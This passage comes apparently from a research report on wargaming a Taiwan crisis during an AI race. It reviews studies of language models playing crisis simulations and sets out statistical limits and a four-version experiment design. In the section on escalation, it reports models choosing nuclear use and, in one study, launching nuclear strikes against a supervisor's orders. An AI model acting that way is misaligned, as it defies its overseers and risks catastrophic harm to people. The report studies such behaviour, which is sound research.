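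These experiments bear on only one part of crisis coupling, the effect of AI use on how a Taiwan crisis unfolds, because they include no teams for AI companies and no contest to reach AGI.

### The same crisis for experts and language models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The conference version covers only the first 107 experts. All three models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

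In the scenario, set in 2026, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president as members of the National Security Council. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

The teams make two moves, with 21 possible actions in total. First, they decide when the ships may fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon, either to pick targets or to operate fully automatically. The second move begins after the president has used the weapon, whatever the teams advised, and a misfire has caused casualties on the Chinese boats. The teams then choose from responses that range from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks, military strikes and an invasion. As in RAND's Day After exercises, the organisers wrote the second move in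 advance and nobody played China.

Lamparth and colleagues had a single model simulate each team by writing a conversation among six players and then stating their decisions. They ran 80 simulated games for each version of the experiment. For 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts on this measure.

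All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three and the most likely to fire at the Chinese boats.

Small changes to the instructions altered the results. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese boats more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire.

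Models that wrote a simulated conversation before deciding made more aggressive choices than models that decided immediately. The conversation brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than them. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. A team with four aggressive actions and two de-escalatory ones scores 2, and a team with twice as many of each scores 4, although the ratio is the same. The models also chose more actions after a conversation, which may explain part of the increase in aggressiveness.

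The simulated players' conversations were a poor substitute for discussion in a real committee. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. An AI team of this kind probably would not have reproduced the split between government and industry in RAND's chip exercise.

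### Two councils against one Chinese team

A game at George Mason University in December 2023 did include a Chinese team. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how nine people formed one American council while GPT-4 played all nine seats on another. The organisers adapted the scenario from one by Stanford's Hoover Institution, whose wargaming group also contributed to *Human vs. Machine*.

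The crisis begins when an American destroyer, the USS Barry, breaks down near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese vessels surround it and drive off an American helicopter with gunfire. University staff played China and responded to each council separately over three turns of about 40 minutes.

| Turn | Situation | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese vessels harass the Barry | Reach the ship, with lethal force if necessary | Use force only if directly threatened, and seek talks |
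| 2 | China blocks trade routes and launches cyberattacks on Taiwan | Threaten to escort merchant ships, and attack Chinese jamming systems secretly | Strengthen cyber defences, and impose limited sanctions |
| 3 | China stops electronics exports and moves troops near Kinmen and Matsu, and a laser disables an American satellite | Impose massive sanctions, begin escorts and promise to defend Taiwan's main island | Raise military readiness, condemn China and explore legal action |
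| Result | | China backs down | China invades Kinmen and Matsu and maintains its blockade |

Taiwan governs Kinmen and Matsu, islands close to the Chinese coast. Jaffer and Jones say that in the game, China took them to prepare to invade Taiwan, but the game ended before the invasion.

They attribute the different endings largely to the human council's greater willingness to confront China. That is plausible, but each council played only once, and the same Chinese team might have chosen differently if it had played again. The team's members were American and may have assumed that Chinese leaders would respond to threats as they themselves would. The team was also exposed to some of the human council's discussions, so it could have judged the humans' determination from their conversation as well as their decisions, but it had no comparable way to judge GPT-4.

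GPT-4 also did not answer some of the organisers' questions, and the organisers chose not to ask again. The Chinese team read GPT-4's decisions as showing a lack of commitment to Taiwan, but incomplete answers may have contributed to this. A fairer test would give several separate Chinese teams the human and GPT-4 decisions in the same written format, without revealing which were which.

Even if the humans' firmness deterred China, the result doesn't show that firmness is safe. The human council had decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, so a bolder Chinese team might have taken the islands from the humans too. Escorting merchant ships could also have led to fighting, as it did in CSIS's blockade games.

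GPT-4's caution in the first turn fits one result from *Human vs. Machine*, in which GPT-4 often told the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. The two studies therefore conflict less than describing one study's AI as aggressive and the other's as timid would suggest.

### AI as an adviser

GPT-4 was more useful for suggesting options than for running the council. It proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human council had not considered. In the debriefing, the human players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often would have adopted them, if someone had suggested them.

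Developers at In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with the CIA, built *Snow Globe*, a system for playing open-ended wargames with language models. According to Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues' *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), the software can advise players during a game, act as allies or opponents, create scenario inputs, judge results or play entire games without people.

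In April 2025, six people used *Snow Globe*'s assistants in a simulated geopolitical crisis involving fictionalised countries. They could choose an assistant's disposition, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Strategist". Three quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three quarters of six is not a whole number, so at least one player probably didn't answer, and the result may come from only four people.

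Disposition had more effect here than in *Human vs. Machine*. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it listed them in detail. But in earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't suit its assigned character. An official who asked such a model to argue for force might get a weak argument without realising it.

All six players had an AI assistant, so the game can't show whether the advice changed their decisions. Testing that would require comparing similar teams with and without an assistant. A Taiwan version could also give some teams an assistant that favours force and others one that favours restraint, to see how easily the advice influences them.

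### Do newer models still escalate?

Language models gained a reputation for escalation partly through a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. In the experiment, as described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models controlled eight countries during a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

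More recent experiments have had mixed results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with graduate students in four simulations. One covered the trade war and rising tensions between the United States and China, with teams for those two countries as well as Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In each round, each team chose one economic, one security and one political action.

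The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so the second-round agreement was about what random picks would produce (17% to 33%). The test's design may explain much of this low agreement, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while each model had to decide both rounds for every country at once.

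Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, although the models mostly justified their decisions by citing stability, cooperation and avoiding risk. A government that judged an AI adviser by its peaceful language could therefore overlook how severe its recommendations were. But Solopova and colleagues mostly combined results from the four simulations, one of which was about a wildfire, so the results don't show how much the models escalated over Taiwan. With six teams making three choices each, the Taiwan simulation could produce at most 18 decisions per round.

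Models behaved more extremely in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

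GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate more when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The possible effect of deadlines matters for Taiwan because a blockade creates one, the day the island's natural gas runs out. A model that seems cautious in an open-ended test might give different advice as that day approached.

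League and Dawson (2026), researchers at a US national laboratory, expected similar escalation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute. Instead, the players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objectives a model is given matter more than its general disposition. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation.

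League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could invent moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a list. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the objectives and how players choose moves. For a Taiwan game, organisers could compare an AI playing Beijing that is ordered to achieve unification with one that sets its own goals.

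AI models still escalated in some games in 2026, but not consistently enough to treat escalation as a fixed trait of AI. The leading companies have released newer models since these tests, and those could behave differently again.

### Could AI players supply the missing runs?

AI players could make it much cheaper to repeat a game. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that they could reduce costs and allow more rigorous analysis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also sees value in testing ideas about nuclear strategy across many simulated scenarios. Language models can play from written instructions alone, without the millions of practice games that the designers of CSIS's invasion game ruled out.

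Running a wargame many times with one model mainly shows how that model behaves. Suppose real officials would open fire in 20% of crises, while a model does so in 40%. After 1,000 runs, researchers would know the model's rate to within about three percentage points, but if they used it to predict what officials would do, their estimate would still be about 20 points too high. League and Dawson argue more generally that repetition cannot remove a bias that every copy of a model shares.

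Using several models would help only if they had different biases. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models agreed slightly more with one another than with the students, perhaps because the models were trained in similar ways.

A model may also repeat what it has read instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Think tanks have published a great deal about a war over Taiwan, so an AI player might reproduce the course of a well-known CSIS game. If so, hundreds of runs would look like independent support for a result the model had learned from its reading. Organisers could check for this by changing the geography or the balance of forces and seeing whether the model's decisions changed.

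Automatic adjudication has a similar weakness. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few seminars in a course on China used language models to speed up adjudication. But if TSMC's fabs survive an invasion in every run adjudicated by the same model, the number of runs is not evidence that they would survive a real one.

AI runs are more useful for finding out which rules deserve attention. The designers of *Intelligence Rising*, for example, could have AI players repeat the game, with a chip cut-off causing a small loss of research capacity in some runs and a large loss in others. If the size of the loss rarely affected who finished first, the designers could spend their limited time with human players on something else. They would still need to check important results with people, who might respond to the loss differently from the models.

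Many runs would also be the right way to find out what an AI adviser would recommend to a president. Panda and Reddie think games played only by AI reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but think the models are worth studying because people and AI may make future decisions together. Researchers would have to test the version officials use, with the same instructions, and repeat the tests after each update. They should also run the tests in both English and Mandarin, since League and Dawson cite evidence that models prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press give answers more favorable to its government.

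## What can these exercises show, and where does their design decide the answer?

A game can reveal possibilities that nobody had considered and show how people reason about them. Most of the exercises on Taiwan or AI do at least one of these well. Measuring how much a Taiwan crisis would change AI development is much harder, and nobody has published an exercise designed to do it.

### Three uses of a game

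Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise how Ellie Bartels, a RAND researcher who designs wargames, divides policy games into four types. Innovation games are meant to produce options that break with the status quo. System exploration games draw out experts' views of how a problem works and may develop. Alternative conditions games compare players' decisions under different circumstances. Evaluation games, which measure players' actions against a standard, are less relevant here because no agreed standard exists for handling a Taiwan war during a race to AGI.

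The other types correspond to three uses: finding possibilities, eliciting reasoning and estimating effects. One run is enough to find a possibility, such as the truce offer that a Taiwanese team made in a CSIS game. To study reasoning, organisers need a good record of what several groups said and why, as RAND has for its Day After exercises. To estimate an effect, they need many runs of at least two versions of the exercise that differ in only one respect.

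When teams playing China in *Intelligence Rising* seized TSMC's fabs to gain compute, they showed that people can find the reasoning for such a move persuasive. This is little evidence that Beijing would do the same. The game provides no evidence about how much the approach of AGI would raise the risk of an invasion, because every run included a race to transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily a teaching tool that is also useful for exploring plausible futures.

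The CSIS invasion game comes closer to estimating effects, because its designers changed assumptions and compared the outcomes. But they usually changed several at once, and they never varied assumptions about AI.

### The case for games that do not predict

Defenders of wargaming mostly agree that games can't forecast. Cancian and colleagues say this about their own results, which they present as data on plausible outcomes. The Hoover Institution considers games mainly valuable for understanding the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome. *What People Think Games Are About* (2025), a short guide from the American defence research organisation CNA, treats players' decisions and "unknown unknowns" as more important than winning.

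Two CNA analysts, Perla and McGrady, give the fullest defence of wargaming in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011). They argue that games affect people more than reports or novels do because players have to act and then face the consequences. This gives players "synthetic experience" of situations they can't safely practise. Perla and McGrady therefore want games to explore events because of their consequences, instead of concentrating on those that seem most probable.

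Their argument suits a Taiwan war during an AI race. No such war has happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past cases. But an official who has had to choose during an exercise between answering a naval commander and answering an AI company with a dangerous model may at least ask for a deputy to handle the company's call.

Games can also expose weaknesses without showing how common they are. Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at CNA, said in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game* that a loss shows how a system will fail, whereas a win is one of countless possible routes to success. In one run of *Intelligence Rising*, a treaty collapsed partly because it had no independent arbiter. Real negotiators could add an arbiter without knowing what share of AI treaties would fail without one.

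The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s are the best-known success of wargaming. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz as saying that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Those attacks also show a limit of wargames, since even that many games left out a tactic that the players could not imagine.

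A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Breeze describes a Russian exercise in April 1914 where officers playing Germany held off one Russian army with a small force, then surrounded and destroyed the other. Four months later, the Russian commanders followed what seemed to be the same plan, and the Germans defeated them in the same way at Tannenberg. Iraq was one of the most wargamed conflicts between 1990 and 2003, according to the USNI Blog, but planners overlooked much of what happened there, including the insurgency.

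### Assumptions that players cannot change

Vividness makes a game useful, but it also makes the game's mistakes persuasive. Perla and McGrady's example is Dark Winter, a two-day exercise held in June 2001 about a smallpox attack, in which former senator Sam Nunn played the American president. The organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infects three others. Nunn later told Congress that the exercise had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the assumed infection rate had made the players almost certain to fail.

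The equivalent assumption in an AI game is the speed of AI progress. In the earlier example, the game starts nine months before superintelligence, and a blockade that stops Taiwan's chips on the first day leaves the world with 45% less compute than expected. If the organisers assume that AI progresses half as fast, players have 18 months and the shortfall grows to about two thirds. The same blockade then matters much more, even if the players make the same choices.

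Excluding an option can influence a game's outcome as much as choosing a number. The organisers of RAND's chip exercise ruled out war, so the American players could only give in or do without Taiwan's chips. The CSIS invasion game has no AI companies, so it could not have shown one abandoning its safety tests. Designers have to leave most of the world out, and these exclusions suited the questions they were asking. But when a game excludes something, its absence from the results doesn't show that it is unimportant.

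Some omissions, such as misconduct, are harder to notice. Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a game in which nobody misbehaves and nothing embarrassing happens. They doubt that any game about the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which few American designers would have thought to include. In a war, an AI company might hide a failed safety test from its own government. *Intelligence Rising* allows for this because players can keep actions secret. A game in which one facilitator speaks for every company would include it only if the facilitator thought of it.

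### Turns of three days and turns of two years

A turn in the CSIS invasion game lasts three and a half days, and a turn in *Intelligence Rising* lasts two years, about 200 times as long. Neither can show how a month-long crisis would change a year of AI work. The CSIS game could cover the month in about nine turns, but the year would take 104, which is more than two weeks of play at six turns a day.

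Each turn of *Intelligence Rising* covers two years, so a month is only about 4% of a turn. Players can't spend week two on the crisis, return to AI in week six and then discover what they missed. The facilitator has to either announce the crisis and its result together or treat the crisis as a condition that lasts the whole turn.

| Exercise | One turn | Whole run | Fixed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
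| CSIS invasion game | 3.5 days | Usually about three weeks | China invades; no political leaders, AI companies or nuclear weapons |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | One meeting | Two meetings, a week apart in the story | No Chinese team; the organisers write both turns in advance |
| AI Futures Project's game | A few months | One run began nine months before superintelligence | The pace of AI follows a forecast |
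| CNAS chip game | One year | Four years | No AI companies |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Two years | Often 10 to 14 years | No team for Taiwan, Japan or TSMC |

The AI Futures Project's turns are the closest to the right length, but the one player who has written about Taiwan's role in that game does not report an attack on the island. Breeze found no public game of a war between the United States and China that lasted more than 30 days, though he wrote in April 2025, before CSIS published its blockade game. That game models Taiwan's fuel supply for up to twenty weeks, which is still less than half a year of AI development.

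A game could change its turn length partway through, with four one-week turns to cover the crisis and then four three-month turns to follow its effects for another year. At half an hour per turn, a run would take four hours, about as long as *Intelligence Rising* takes.

This would not fully solve the problem because, as Perla and McGrady point out, players still make decisions in real time however fast the game's calendar moves. Someone who has played the president for a few hours is not exhausted the way a real president would be in the fourth week of a war. The two-action limit in *Intelligence Rising* partly makes up for this, but the designers decided how scarce attention would be.

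### Who made the decision?

An umpire's ruling can decide a game's outcome as completely as its rules can. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost $250 million, Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy forces and sank 19 US ships in the first ten minutes. Breeze recounts that the adjudicator then ruled that the attack would not have happened, refloated the ships and restricted Van Riper's forces. One reason was that real troops needed the ships for live training. Van Riper resigned his command, and the Americans went on to win. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts Perla's definition of a wargame, which excludes actual forces. A game without them would have avoided this conflict between the wargame and the training.

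Rulings in *Intelligence Rising* are less crude, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences among the three facilitators, such as in how they handle a government nationalising a company or decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. Both matter for crisis coupling. Suppose one facilitator makes nationalisation difficult and also happens to run most of the games in which China attacks Taiwan. That facilitator's rulings would then make governments appear reluctant to take over AI companies in wartime. Organisers could prevent this by writing the ruling down beforehand, or by having every facilitator run each version equally often.

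A larger problem is that Americans and Europeans have made most of the Chinese decisions in these exercises. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert military teams playing an enemy are limited by their own view of the world, and the players at Syracuse had no access to China's secret plans. Michaels and Williams add that most wargames portray the Chinese armed forces as competent and operating at peak efficiency, although those forces last fought a major conflict in 1979. Leaders in Beijing may have doubts that a Western player doesn't think to imitate.

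More runs with the same kind of player would only measure Western ideas about China more precisely. A better check would be to give the same role to Chinese and American specialists and compare their choices. If the two groups disagreed about whether American progress in AI justified an attack, readers would know not to rely on either. Agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because a Chinese academic willing to take part may still think differently from Xi Jinping.

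Readers also see only some of the games. Cancian and colleagues complain that many leaked results from classified games look self-serving, because they support programmes that the agency running the game already favoured. Organisers without such an interest can also mislead readers by choosing the most interesting games to write up. Suppose fighting over Taiwan breaks out in 4 of 20 games, and the organisers publish detailed accounts of those four and one quiet game. Fighting would appear in 80% of the published accounts, though it happened in 20% of the games.

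In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Bartels says that reports too often give a game's findings without explaining its design. This is particularly risky when the designers are contractors, who have an incentive to please their clients. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data, which would let outsiders look for patterns across many games and would be most useful if it included unremarkable games too.

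Professional designers know these dangers well. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve and colleagues, 2004), a catalogue of how wargames fail or get misused, began with five types of problem Rubel had identified. Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College then expanded the list fourfold.

### How much can a few runs show?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that compute led China to seize the fabs in around a third of their most recent runs. If that was 5 of 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 15% to 58%, so such seizures could be fairly unusual or could happen in more than half of these games.

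Even this wide interval is too narrow for any claim about the real world. It is calculated as if the 15 runs were a random sample of all the games that similar players might play under the same rules. It therefore estimates how often such players would seize the fabs, not the chance that a government would.

Unanimous results call for the same caution. China won none of the three runs of CSIS's base scenario. Even if it had a 63% chance of winning each run under those rules, it would win none of the three about 5% of the time (0.37³). In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players considered cooperation with China vital. Even if only 47% of such groups held that view, all four would hold it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The reasons players gave are more informative than these counts.

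The number of people in a study can also make it look larger than it is. The first results from Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* covered 107 experts in 21 teams. Teammates made each decision together, so the study had only 21 separate results per decision.

### Games as experiments

*Human vs. Machine* is a good model for measuring effects because it is an experimental wargame. The organisers randomly gave each team one of four versions of the first move, in which the new AI weapon was either accurate or inaccurate and its crew was either well or poorly trained. In the second move, China either wanted to escalate or preferred to keep things as they were. Because teams got their versions at random, a difference in results between versions that is too large to be a coincidence must come from the versions themselves.

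With 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found that China's attitude affected the experts' decisions, and they detected no effect from the crew's training. The weapon's accuracy seemed to matter, but they couldn't be confident because each combination of conditions in the first move had only about five teams.

Bartels would probably object to using games this way. She advises decision-makers not to choose a wargame if they want a numerical answer, and to "learn from wargames, rather than prove with wargames". Her advice is sound for a percentage taken from one set of games. A comparison between versions of a game is more reliable, because an error that affects every version equally cancels out. If players drop safety measures 20 percentage points too often in every version, the differences between versions remain correct. But if Western players overreact only in versions that involve Taiwan,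 the comparison will be wrong, and running more games won't correct it.

### A four-version test of crisis coupling

An experiment on crisis coupling would need four versions of the same game: one with a Taiwan crisis, one with imminent AGI, one with both and one with neither. The organisers would assign teams to them at random, and record whether an AI company dropped its safeguards, for example by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised. Suppose this happened in the following shares of games:

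| | No Taiwan crisis | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is distant | 20% | 30% |
| AGI is imminent | 30% | 70% |

Companies drop their safeguards in 20% of the games with neither a Taiwan crisis nor imminent AGI. Either one alone raises that share by 10 percentage points, so the two together would raise it to 40% if their effects simply added up. The share in games with both is 70%, which is 30 points higher. This test uses that extra effect to measure coupling, meaning whether a Taiwan crisis does more damage to AI safety when AGI is near.

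This definition assumes that the two effects add. If each factor instead multiplied the original rate by 1.5, the expected rate with both factors would be 45%, and the extra effect would fall to 25 percentage points. Researchers should choose between adding and multiplying the effects before they see the results.

The experiment would need about 276 games, or 69 for each of the four versions, because the estimate combines the random variation of all four. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). This is 0.16 for the version with neither factor and 0.21 for each of the others, which adds up to 0.79. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.30, the number of games per version is then (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.79 ÷ 0.30², or about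 69.

None of the larger exercises described here had this purpose, but their sizes show how demanding it is. The next table gives each exercise's approximate chance of detecting the 30-point effect if its organisers had divided its runs equally among the four versions.

| Exercise | Runs | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS invasion game | 24 | 13% |
| CSIS blockade game | 26 | 14% |
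| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 | 20% |
| *Human vs. Machine*, full study | 48 teams | 22% |
| RAND's Day After games, to autumn 2025 | 52 | 23% |
| Four-version test | 276 | 80% |

The exercises in the table add up to 193 runs. A smaller effect would take many more games to detect. If companies dropped their safeguards in 55% of the games with both factors, the extra effect would be 15 points, and the test would need about 289 games for each of the four versions, or 1,156 in all.

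At the pace of the *Intelligence Rising* study, 276 games would take about 25 years. RAND's format is more promising, since a session lasts two hours and RAND has run hundreds of them, though on many different scenarios. With teams as small as those in *Human vs. Machine*, which averaged four or five people, the test would need about 1,200 participants. The organisers could script the Chinese government's actions, which would normally be a weakness but here would keep the four versions alike. They would have to add players to represent AI companies and let the first decisions affect later events.

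Researchers could learn more from each game, and might need fewer games, if they recorded how many weeks of testing a company keeps instead of only whether it drops its safeguards. Whoever judges the safety decisions should not know which version the team played. The researchers would also have to decide what happens in the versions without a Taiwan crisis. If nothing happens, they will measure the combined effect of conflict and distraction. If players face another emergency, such as a huge earthquake in California, the researchers will be able to see more clearly which effects are specific to a Taiwan crisis.

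AI players could complete 276 games quickly, but the results would show how the AI models play. More generally, adding technology to a wargame does not necessarily make the analysis more rigorous, according to a War on the Rocks article about the US Naval War College's methods.

A cheaper approach is to use games only for the part of the problem that depends on people's decisions. *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (Davis, 2022) describes a cycle called model-game-model, in which analysts build a model, play a game and use what they learn to improve the model. A chip supply model could calculate how much compute each company has left after a blockade, and players could then decide how much of it to use for safety. In another article for War on the Rocks, Bartels also expects stronger results from combining games with models and exercises than from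 games alone.

The four-version test would measure only how a Taiwan crisis affects AI safety, because the organisers impose the crisis. To study how the prospect of AGI affects China's decision to attack, they would have to leave that decision to a Chinese team and compare games in which AGI is imminent with games in which it is distant. Suppose the team attacks in 30% of games when AGI is distant. With 69 games of each kind, the researchers could reliably detect an effect only if imminent AGI raised that share to at least about 53%.
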